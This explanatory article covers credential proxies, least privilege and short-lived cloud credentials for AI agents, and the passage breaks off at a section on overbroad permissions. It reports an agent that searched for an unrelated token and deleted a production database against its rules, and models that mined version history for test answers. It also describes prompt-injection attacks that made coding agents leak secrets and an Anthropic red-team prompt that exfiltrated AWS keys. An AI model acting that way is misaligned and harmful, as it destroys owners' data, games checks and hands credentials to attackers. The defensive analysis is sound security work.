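# Keeping Cloud Credentials Away from AI Agents: Least Privilege and Access Through a Proxy

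## What the pattern is and where it comes from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands and calling online services, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies increasingly run agents in the cloud, on rented computers and storage. Nearly every useful action there is a request to a service that requires a credential (a key, token or password that proves who is calling). The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it the credentials. A widely recommended alternative is to keep them in a separate program, called a proxy, and send the agent's requests through it. Vendors also call the proxy a broker, a gateway or a credential vault.

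### One request through the proxy

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise last month's sales, and the figures are in a private file in the company's cloud storage. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where its commands and code run. The model writes a command to fetch the file, and the command produces a request to the storage service's cloud API, the interface through which programs operate the service. The request names the file and the operation, a read, but carries no credential. If it went straight to the storage service, the service would reject it.

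Instead the request goes to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and, in a well-built system, is the only thing the sandbox can reach. The proxy checks the request against its allowlist, the list of destinations and operations it permits, which includes reads from this storage service. It then adds the company's real credential, a step called credential injection, and forwards the request. The storage service checks the credential as usual and returns the file, which the proxy passes on. The agent gets the sales figures without the key ever entering the sandbox.

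The proxy is worth the extra step because cloud credentials are easy to misuse once copied, and agents read text that may contain malicious instructions. Many cloud credentials are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds a copy. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a static key doesn't prove who the caller is, and that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents also spend much of their time reading text that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, that text contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows as if its user had given them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a code repository whose README file contains unusual instructions that its coding agent, Claude Code, might work into its actions. If the agent also holds a bearer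 credential, those instructions can tell it to send the credential to someone else.

Developers train models to resist prompt injection, with some success. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attackers on one benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Later models may well do better, but the argument for the proxy doesn't depend on the exact rate. Training changes what an agent tends to do, and an attacker who can easily try again needs only one success. The proxy keeps the credential out of the sandbox, so the agent can't leak it, no matter who or what is directing the agent.

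### Ideas from the age of shared computers

The reasoning behind the proxy is decades older than language models. It comes from when many people shared one large computer, and its designers had to stop them from reading or damaging one another's files.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Existing defences were good at keeping outsiders out, but the panel worried about a "malicious user" who was authorised to use the system and could write and run programs on it. An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position because it has authorised access and can run arbitrary code, which an attacker may be choosing.

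The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson pictured the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the sales example, the cell in the agent's row and the file's column contains "read".

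A mechanism of this kind had to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the check can grant himself whatever he likes.
- It must always be invoked. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works.

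Anderson gave the example of a Honeywell computer of the time that failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even while acting for a user. The operating system itself couldn't count as the monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to verify.

The modern design follows two of the requirements directly. The proxy runs outside the sandbox so that code the agent runs can't rewrite its rules, and engineers close every other network route so that no request can avoid it. The requirement that the monitor be small is harder to meet. LiteLLM, one of the proxies that Anthropic's guide lists, also limits request rates and routes traffic to many providers of language models, and each feature adds code that someone must check. By the same requirements,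 a well-trained model is a poor substitute for a monitor, because a cleverly written web page can change the model's behaviour and nobody can test the model completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), published three years after Anderson's study, set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The best known is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. For an agent, least privilege applies to the credential that the proxy adds. A credential that can only read the sales folder limits the harm even if every other safeguard fails, whereas an administrator's key still carries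 full administrator privileges when it is kept behind a proxy.

Complete mediation, another of the eight, requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, so a proxy that serves several agents must be able to tell them apart. They also advised designers to distrust any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. The proxy therefore checks each request instead of admitting an agent once at the start of its work. A third principle, fail-safe defaults, bases access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, which is why the proxy uses an allowlist. A mistake in an allowlist tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something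 through and may go unnoticed for a long time.

Saltzer and Schroeder's "protected subsystem", described in the same paper, is probably the closest ancestor of the credential proxy. It is a collection of programs and data in which only those programs can touch the data directly, and everyone else must call the programs at fixed entry points. Credential injection has the same basic structure, with a cloud key in place of the data and the proxy in place of the programs. An outside caller can have the key used on its behalf, under conditions, without being able to read it.

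The last of the older ideas is a warning about what such a helper may do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no authority over that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

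Hardy traced the accident to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had both its own permissions and those of the user who ran it, and it couldn't specify which to use for a particular file. Banning output to other directories would have broken legitimate uses, and banning output to the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a file and authorise its use. A user could then have directed the compiler's output only to a file for which they held such a reference.

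Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* applies the label to agents, and it fits because an agent's permissions come from its employer while its instructions may come from anywhere. The label also fits the proxy, which adds the company's credential to any request that satisfies its rules, whether the request originated with the user or with a poisoned document. Hardy objected to systems in which one mechanism tells a program which file to use and another supplies the authority to use it. Awkwardly for the whole design, credential injection divides the work in exactly this way, with the agent naming the file and the proxy supplying the authority. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach prevents its theft, but preventing its misuse depends on narrow permissions and on the rules for requests.

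### Who recommends it now

Anthropic's deployment guide calls the proxy "the recommended approach" to managing an agent's credentials. The guide claims four benefits: the agent never sees the credentials, the proxy can restrict the agent to permitted endpoints, the proxy can log every request, and the secrets are stored in one secure location instead of with each agent.

These arguments rest on the design, and the guide offers no measurements to support them. The first is the strongest because it follows almost from logic alone, but it holds only if the sandbox contains no other copy of a credential. The guide warns that even read-only access to a directory of source code can expose credentials stored there. The second depends on the allowlist, since the agent can still send data to any destination it permits. The third, logging, helps investigators, and the agent can't reach a log kept outside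 the sandbox. But when a poisoned document has steered the agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, as Anthropic acknowledges. The fourth is mainly an administrative gain, because an operator can replace a key once without hunting for copies.

Anthropic doesn't prescribe the full arrangement for everyone. A developer with an agent on a laptop has different needs from a company that processes customer data, and the guide presents the proxy as most useful where an agent handles untrusted content or several customers share a system. For cloud deployments, it recommends running the agent on a private network with no internet gateway and blocking all outbound traffic except to the proxy, which validates requests, adds credentials and keeps the log. It also recommends giving the agent's own cloud account minimal permissions and routing sensitive access through the proxy "where possible".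 Because of that qualification, an agent in a recommended deployment may still have some cloud permissions of its own.

Hartman, an instructor at the security training organisation SANS, proposes a variant in an Internet-Draft, an early proposal to the body that sets internet standards. In his design, one component decides on each request but holds no credentials, and a second issues credentials only on signed approvals from the first. An attacker would have to compromise both. The agent does receive a token in this version, but it expires within seconds or minutes and works only with the agent's own cryptographic identity, so a stolen copy is of little use. Hartman is promoting his own draft, and his article reports no deployment of it.

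In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies warn that attackers can steal an agent's keys or tokens when organisations keep them static, share them among agents or protect them poorly. They want each agent to have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, and they want systems to deny access to any agent or key missing from a trusted registry. They also insist on least privilege, giving the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The agencies call this a confused deputy and note that the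 audit records would look legitimate.

The agencies come close to recommending a proxy. They call for "centralised policy decision points for each action" and warn that if a permission is checked only at startup, an attacker can exploit the stale approval. Both points restate the older principle of complete mediation. But their advice on designing, developing and deploying agents doesn't tell organisations to keep service credentials outside the agent's environment or to have a proxy add them. They refer instead to embedding identity mechanisms in agents. Their boldest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

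Giving every agent its own key is compatible with a design in which the agent holds no cloud credentials, as long as the key serves only to identify the agent to the proxy and the proxy keeps the separate credential that the cloud service accepts. But if one credential serves many agents, the cloud service can't tell them apart, and only the proxy's log can show which agent was responsible. NIST objects to shared credentials because they leave such gaps in accountability. In its post, NIST argues for giving agents their own short-lived, tightly scoped credentials and, like the joint guidance, doesn't recommend a credential proxy.

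NIST's formal project has not yet recommended any design. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked industry how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and which controls could limit the damage after a successful prompt injection. They also asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A proxy has the same difficulty, because somebody has to write its allowlist in advance. The paper lists candidate standards, including OAuth, a common system for delegating access through tokens, and SPIFFE, a framework that gives programs cryptographic identities, but it doesn't mention a credential proxy. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference talk, reports over 600 formal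 responses. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses in place of AI), announces a summary of those comments and invites more. The practice guide that Booth and colleagues planned as the final product has not yet been published.

The main objection to the proxy is that it keeps all the secrets in one place, which is the fourth of the benefits Anthropic lists. Whoever takes over the proxy can use every credential in it, and if the proxy stops, every agent that depends on it stops too. Hartman cites the compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 as a case of attackers going where the keys were concentrated, and ASD's ACSC advises against relying on any single security mechanism. Under another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least common mechanism, designers should minimise whatever all users share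 and depend on, because a fault in it harms everyone at once. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design may depart from one if its builders have accounted for the danger.

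## What goes wrong when an agent holds cloud credentials

Without a proxy, copies of secrets are usually scattered around the machine where the agent works, though keeping every secret in one proxy is also a risk. Often nobody decides to give the agent these credentials. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, describes how coding agents inherit whatever credentials a developer's machine already holds, such as the key for logging in to servers or the saved login of a cloud provider's command-line tool. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that an agent a developer starts on a laptop has the developer's permissions, so it can open any file the developer can.

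### Where an agent finds credentials

Environment variables are named values that a program gets when it starts and normally passes to any program it launches. Developers often put keys in them to keep the keys out of the source code. But one short command prints every variable, so an agent that can run commands can read a key meant for only one of its tools.

An attack on Railway, a company that hosts customers' applications and databases, suggests why these variables are valuable to attackers. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, write that in October 2026 an intruder obtained and decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. They believe the intruder wanted keys for AI providers, to sell to people who train their own models on another model's answers. The intruder got in through Railway's own systems, not through a customer's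 agent, but an agent that can read such variables can leak the same keys, including the one it uses to reach its own language model.

Attackers can also steal credentials from configuration files. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) command-line tool keeps access keys as plain text in a file called ~/.aws/credentials. The file usually has the same name and location on every machine, so an attacker can write instructions for stealing it without knowing anything else about the victim. Other tools have similar files. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, and collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code also used AI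 command-line tools already on those machines to search for secrets.

Source code contains keys that programmers typed in while testing and then forgot. Deleting a key from the current version leaves it in the project's version history, which agents can also read. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a version history for the answers to a coding test. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the security company GitGuardian, which found about 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub during 2024. It found at least one in 4.61% of the 69.6 million public projects it scanned. Kenney and colleagues caution that the figure comes from a vendor and that a detected key may no longer work. The count also leaves out private projects, where companies do much of their work with agents.

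An agent running on a cloud machine may be able to get credentials that nobody stored there. An administrator can give the machine a role, which is a named set of cloud permissions that a program can take on for a limited time. Programs on the machine then get the role's credentials from the metadata service at a fixed internal address. These credentials are temporary, which makes them better than a permanent key in a file. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, AWS replaces them automatically at least five minutes before the old ones expire. However, the service gives them to any program on the machine that requests them, including commands the agent runs.

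In a newer version of the AWS service, a program must first request a session token and then present it when asking for the role's credentials. AWS's *Unsecured Credentials*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes the theft of these credentials from machines where the newer version is optional or switched off. The token helps against an attacker who can only trick a web application into fetching an address. It does little against an agent that can run commands, because the agent can make both requests, and AWS's documentation includes a ready-made command for doing so. Engineers therefore have to block the sandbox's access to the service altogether.

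Kenney and colleagues list where copies of a credential can end up once an agent has read it: the model's context (the text it is currently working from), conversation histories, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages. Companies commonly scan their code for leaked keys, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that an agent can leak a secret in temporary output that nobody saves in a form a scanner could check.

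### Why stopping the agent is not enough

A bearer credential isn't tied to the agent's process, so a stolen copy keeps working from any other machine after the agent is stopped. A permanent key works until someone revokes it, which requires noticing the theft.

Temporary credentials limit how long the problem lasts but don't remove it. They last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, and 12 hours by default, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. Removing the person who started the agent from the company's login system doesn't end the session. AWS warns that a role an employee has already assumed stays usable until its session expires, up to 12 hours later.

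AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS can't recall a temporary credential but checks its permissions at every request. An administrator can make a stolen credential useless by changing those permissions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a rule that refuses every request made with a credential issued before a chosen time. The rule doesn't affect permanent keys or credentials issued after that time, so an agent that is still running can fetch a new credential from the metadata service. The operator has to stop the agent first and then set a cut-off later than its last fetch.

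Railway's break-in had the same gap between removing the attacker and cancelling what the attacker took. Railway had shut the attacker out by 09:24 UTC on 21 October and invalidated all its users' sessions and tokens at 20:19, almost eleven hours later. Railway had issued those tokens itself, but a customer's stolen key for an AI provider would keep working until the customer or the provider cancelled it.

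### Instructions from an outsider

The best-known way to turn an agent against its owner is to put instructions in outside material that the agent reads, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) calls indirect prompt injection. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of rule files and project templates that developers download to make a coding assistant more useful. The assistant receives the developer's and the attacker's instructions as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart.

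Ganesan describes a 2026 attack called Comment and Control, in which the attacker planted an instruction in the title of a pull request, a proposed change to a software project. Several coding agents running in automated build systems followed it and leaked the project's secrets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a similar attack through a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking program. The ticket caused Cursor, a coding agent, to leak secrets from the project and files from the user's own computer, such as AWS credentials.

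Withholding the credentials would have stopped the theft of keys in both cases, because the agents could only leak what they could read. In Comment and Control, blocking unfamiliar destinations would have failed because the agents leaked the secrets through the code-hosting site they needed for their work.

In a 2025 attack on agents connected to GitHub through MCP, an attacker posted a malicious issue, a kind of public bug report, in a public project. An agent read it, went through the user's private projects and published their contents in a public pull request. The attacker never needed the user's token, because the agent used it to read the projects and open the pull request, which are ordinary operations. A proxy holding the same token would have added it to the same requests. Ganesan traces the incident to the token's broad access, which covered every project the user could reach.

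Kenney and colleagues roughly estimate this difference. They score each threat by likelihood and impact, up to a maximum of 25, before and after moving credentials into a vault outside the agent's reach. The score for an agent finding a credential in its environment falls from 20 to 4, but the score for a credential with excessive permissions falls only from 20 to 15. The scores are their own judgements, and their company makes such a vault. The smaller reduction is more believable, because a vendor has little reason to understate what its product can do.

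### A user tricked into giving the order

In February 2026, Anthropic staged an attack on its own staff and systems as a red-team exercise. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code and run it. Most of the prompt read like routine task instructions, but the setup steps included reading ~/.aws/credentials, encoding the contents and sending them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

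That success rate is far higher than on the benchmark, where only about 0.1% of single prompt injections succeeded. The 24 of 25 come from repeats of one prompt, so they show that this attack worked reliably once someone had pasted it in, not how often employees fall for such emails. Anthropic also doesn't say which Claude model it used. But the main difference is who appeared to be giving the instructions. Developers train models to treat instructions in a web page or document as suspect, because the user didn't ask for them. In this attack, the user gave the instructions by pasting in the prompt. Anthropic explains that its defences in the model are based on what the user intends, so a classifier that screens for suspicious behaviour had nothing unusual to detect.

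Users can also have legitimate reasons to give such orders. A developer setting up a new server, for instance, may want an agent to read a credentials file and pass a key to another system. The model couldn't see the email that prompted the request, and the employee who pasted it believed it was harmless. Asking the employee to approve each step might not have helped much, since Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests.

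Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing, which is probably too generous to the model. Encoding a file of keys and sending it to an unfamiliar address is suspicious whoever asks for it, and a careful contractor might have stopped to check. Developers could train models to refuse this combination, but the models would then refuse some legitimate work too, and an attacker could disguise the request in another way.

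Withholding the credential would have prevented this theft because Claude would have had no keys to send, however convincing the email was. Anthropic similarly concludes that keeping the ~/.aws directory out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing request would have stopped it. Neither defence depends on the model or the employee noticing the attack. However, a phished employee could still ask an agent to fetch confidential files through a proxy, and the proxy would have no more access to the email than the model had.

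After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat, until someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack. The prompt had depended on tricking an employee, but now it could reach an agent directly as an indirect injection. The team added a marker string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### An agent acting on its own initiative

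PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, lost its database without any attacker being involved. It kept its data on Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that the company's founder, Crane, wrote before he knew whether Railway could recover anything.

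According to Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it had authority over Railway's whole API. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume holding the production database, which customers were using, along with the volume's backups. Crane says this took nine seconds and left him with a backup three months old.

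Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession" got a lot of press attention, but it's weak evidence of why the deletion happened because the model produced it on request after the event. Crane's point about the written rules is more useful. He says the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and it ran one anyway.

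Railway's own post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, that nobody had told it to delete a database, and that the API deleted it immediately with no way to undo it. Immediate deletion was already a problem for human users. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

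The two accounts disagree about tokens and backups. Crane wrote that "every token is effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab says this token had account-wide access, but that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. So Crane's description fits his own token but not every Railway token. His complaint still has some force because, apart from a system for outside applications, the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, not which operations it can perform. None of them is limited to managing domains, as Crane thought his was.

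Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. In a 27 April post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane said Railway had recovered the data, which supports Abdelwahab's account. But for more than a day, Railway hadn't been able to tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and his customers had been rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails.

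Railway then changed its API so that deleted volumes remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from its website already did. Railway (2026) announced the change on 1 May, saying that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" could no longer destroy data in one step. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups.

Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have saved the database, provided the agent had no other access to Railway, because Railway would have rejected the request. But if PocketOS had put the same account-wide token in a proxy that let through any request to Railway, the agent could have deleted the volume without having to search for a token. To prevent that, PocketOS would have needed a narrower token or a proxy rule against deleting volumes. Railway's 48-hour delay would have worked with or without the proxy, since Crane was already contacting the company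 within ten minutes of the deletion.

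## Narrow and short-lived cloud permissions

PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains, which Railway didn't offer. The largest cloud providers allow much finer control. On AWS, an administrator can restrict a credential to particular operations on particular files and have it expire after 15 minutes. Such a credential can do less damage if it is misused, whether the agent or a proxy holds it.

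Suppose a company runs an agent every night to write a sales report. The company keeps its files in acme-data, a bucket (a named container) in AWS's storage service. The agent has to read the files whose names begin with "sales/" and write one file, "reports/nightly.csv". Cloud providers call a shared beginning like "sales/" a prefix, and it works much like a folder. The bucket also holds payroll records and customer contracts.

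### How AWS decides whether to allow a request

AWS keeps permissions in policies, which are documents listing operations, the resources they apply to, and whether to allow or deny them. Administrators can attach policies to a role, to a resource such as a bucket, or to all of an organisation's accounts. AWS refuses any request that no policy allows, unless it comes from the account's root user, who has full access by default.

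According to its documentation (AWS, 2025), AWS first looks for an explicit denial in any policy that applies, and refuses the request if it finds one. It then checks the request against the limits the organisation has set across its accounts. These limits grant no permissions, but a request has to fall within them. Next, AWS looks for a policy on the bucket or the role that grants the permission. Finally, it checks any limits on the role or on the session in which a program is using the role.

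The company's agent uses a role called "reporting", which has this policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": ["arn:aws:s3:::acme-data",
                   "arn:aws:s3:::acme-data/*"] }
  ]
}
```

Here "s3" is the storage service and the asterisks are wildcards, so the role can perform any operation on the bucket and every file in it. A policy like this is tempting because it is quick to write and never blocks a legitimate job.

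### Taking on the role for one night's work

A program takes on a role by making a request described in AWS's *AssumeRole*. For the nightly report, it works like this:

1. A scheduler, which starts the job and runs outside the agent's sandbox, asks AWS for the reporting role. It names the session "nightly-report", asks for 900 seconds and attaches a session policy, which narrows the role's permissions for this session only.
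2. AWS checks the role's trust policy, a separate document that lists who may take on the role.
3. AWS returns a temporary credential, made up of an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token, along with its expiry time.
4. The job signs its requests with the credential, and AWS checks the policies again at every request.

Role sessions have tighter time limits than AWS's temporary credentials in general. They last one hour by default. A program can request as little as 15 minutes, or as much as 12 hours if the administrator allows it for that role. When a program uses one role to take on another, the limit is one hour.

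The scheduler attaches this session policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-data/sales/*" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-data/reports/nightly.csv" }
  ]
}
```

The session gets only the permissions that appear in both policies. If the agent tries to delete a sales file, AWS denies the request because the session policy doesn't allow deletion, even though the role's policy does. A session policy can't add permissions. If this session policy listed a second bucket, the agent still couldn't open it, because the role has no permission for that bucket. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* has a similar example, in which a role can read, write and delete files and a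 session policy removes the delete permission.

A thief who copied a credential issued without the session policy could read or alter the payroll records and contracts, or delete everything in the bucket. The thief could also rewrite the bucket's own policy to admit an outside account, which would keep its access after the stolen credential expired. With the narrow credential, the thief could only read the sales files and overwrite the nightly report. That would still be a loss if the figures are confidential, and managers might act on a forged report, but the payroll records and contracts would be safe. The thief would also have to know the names of the sales files, because the policy doesn't allow listing them. The agent needs those names too, so the company must either permit listing or supply them with the task.

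AWS applies a session policy only if the program taking on the role attaches one. An agent that can request the role can leave the policy out and get everything the role allows. The company therefore has to attach the session policy outside the sandbox, or give the report its own role with the narrow policy permanently attached. A separate role is simpler for a job that never changes. Session policies suit jobs whose needs vary between runs, although AWS limits their text to 2,048 characters.

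### Exceptions to the intersection rule

If only the role's policy grants permissions, a session's permissions are the intersection of that policy, the session policy and any organisational limits, minus explicit denials. But a bucket can also have its own policy, and AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that within one account the permissions granted by the role and by the bucket add together.

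Whether the session policy limits the bucket's grants depends on whom the bucket's policy names. According to AWS, a grant to the role stays within the session policy, but a grant to one particular session doesn't. For requests within a single account, the full rule is roughly:

effective permissions = L ∩ [(S ∩ (P ∪ B₁)) ∪ B₂] − D

L stands for the organisational limits, S for the session policy, P for the role's policy and D for explicit denials. B₁ is what the bucket's policy grants to the role, and B₂ is what it grants directly to the session. If the bucket's policy grants nothing, this reduces to the usual summary. A permissions boundary, an optional cap on a role, limits the same terms as the session policy.

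Suppose a colleague edited the bucket's policy to let the session "nightly-report" delete files, so that the nightly job could clear out old ones. AWS would allow the deletions even though the session policy above doesn't mention them. AWS documents a similar trap in which the bucket's policy names everyone and adds a condition that narrows the grant to one role. This looks equivalent to naming the role, but session policies don't limit this grant. An explicit denial overrides both kinds of grant, so a cautious administrator explicitly denies deletion instead of leaving it out.

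Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview* describes exchanging an access token for one that works only on listed storage buckets, with a maximum set of permissions for each and optional conditions on file names. A condition that lets a program read files with a given name prefix can still stop it from listing them, because listing is an operation on the bucket. The bigger drawback is that the method covers only Cloud Storage, according to Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential*. For other services, Google suggests creating several service accounts, which are identities for programs, each with different permissions.

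On Azure, a program can create a signed storage token called a user delegation SAS. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* explains that its holder gets only the permissions that both the token and its creator have. Microsoft says these tokens can last up to seven days, so anyone who wants a 15-minute limit has to set it. Petri's *User-Bound User Delegation SAS in Azure Storage* describes a variant tied to a particular user, which makes a stolen copy less useful.

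### How much expiry helps

If a company replaces a key at regular intervals and a thief copies it at a random moment, the stolen key stays valid for half the interval on average. That is 45 days for a key replaced every 90 days and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute credential, which is 8,640 times shorter. With AWS's default lifetime of one hour, the average is 30 minutes.

These averages apply only if the thief steals a single credential at a random time. A prompt injection takes effect while the agent is working, often soon after it has received a fresh credential, so the thief may have most of the 15 minutes to use it. An attacker who keeps control of the agent can also copy each new credential, so expiry gives no protection until someone stops the agent. Expiry helps most with leaks that nobody notices, such as a credential in an old log or a project's version history, because a 15-minute credential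 has almost certainly expired by the time a stranger finds it there.

A short lifetime does much less to limit fast damage. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and 7.5 minutes is 50 times as long. A thief downloading at 100 megabytes a second could copy 45 gigabytes in 7.5 minutes, probably more than enough for the company's sales files. Revoking the credential may not be quick enough either, as AWS warns that policy changes can need a few minutes to take effect. Narrow permissions do limit fast damage, because a credential without permission to delete can't be used to delete anything at any point in its lifetime.

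### Whose permissions the agent uses

Giving the nightly report its own role makes sense because no particular person asks for each report. A separate role works less well for an assistant that many employees share. If the assistant has its own identity and can read finance files, an engineer can ask it for documents the engineer isn't allowed to open, which is the confused deputy problem again. Having the assistant act under each user's identity solves that problem, but the assistant can then reach everything the user can, and the logs may not show which of them took an action.

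Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes a demonstration that gives an agent only the permissions it shares with its user. One user, Alice, can read engineering and finance files, and so can a summarising agent. When Alice delegates a task to the agent, a gateway issues it an AWS credential for those two departments' files. Another user, Carol, can read only human resources files. She and the agent have no permissions in common, so the gateway refuses the request before contacting AWS.

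The gateway must identify both the calling agent and the person it is working for. Red Hat uses SPIFFE to identify the agent by its workload identity, which a platform gives to a running program so that nobody has to store a permanent key for it. Red Hat identifies the person through token exchange, an OAuth procedure in which a program trades one token for another. Ganesan explains that the new token can carry both a subject, the person the agent is working for, and an actor, the agent itself. If one agent passes work to another, Red Hat's tokens record the whole chain.

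The gateway then turns the shared permissions into a session policy and assumes an AWS role with that policy applied. In the demonstration, the session lasts 15 minutes. Red Hat argues that AWS is a backstop because a bug in the gateway can't grant more than the session policy allows. That is only partly right because the gateway writes the session policy, so if a bug put the wrong department in it, AWS would enforce the wrong limit. The role's own policy is a firmer backstop, but if the role is broad, a faulty session policy can still grant too much access.

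Sharing permissions in this way also falls short of least privilege. Alice may want a summary of one engineering document, but her agent can read every file in both departments. To narrow its permissions, somebody would have to work out in advance what each task needs. This takes a few minutes for the nightly report. For an assistant that gets a different request every time, the estimate can easily be too broad, or so narrow that the task fails.

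### Keys that cannot be copied

Red Hat's agent still holds a bearer credential that someone could steal. Hardware-bound keys prevent this theft. A security chip creates a private key and never releases it, so a program can use the chip to sign a message but can't copy the key. Such keys already serve as passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites, but a passkey normally requires a person to touch a sensor or confirm each login.

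Ganesan proposes an equivalent for agents. A separate program called the Agent Authenticator holds a different hardware key for each service. A person signs a mandate stating which services the agent may use, for which actions and until when. When the agent wants to call a service, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a one-time challenge from the service. The service then returns a short-lived token that is useless without the same key. The signature also covers the service's address. The program that launches the agent and manages its network connections reads that address from the live connection, so the model can't choose it. An attacker's website therefore can't trick the agent into obtaining a signature that works for another service.

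Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, and the design addresses theft much better than misuse. An agent under prompt injection can still request anything the mandate allows, so Ganesan wants a person to approve high-risk actions on their own device. Malicious software on the same machine can also ask the authenticator for a signature. The authenticator is supposed to refuse any program it didn't start, though Ganesan acknowledges that this is hard to verify on some platforms. For services that don't support such keys, the authenticator would obtain ordinary tokens through a broker and keep them away from the model, as a credential proxy does.

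### How often permissions are too broad

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege in 1975, and most organisations still don't achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) supports this with three figures, which measure rather different things.

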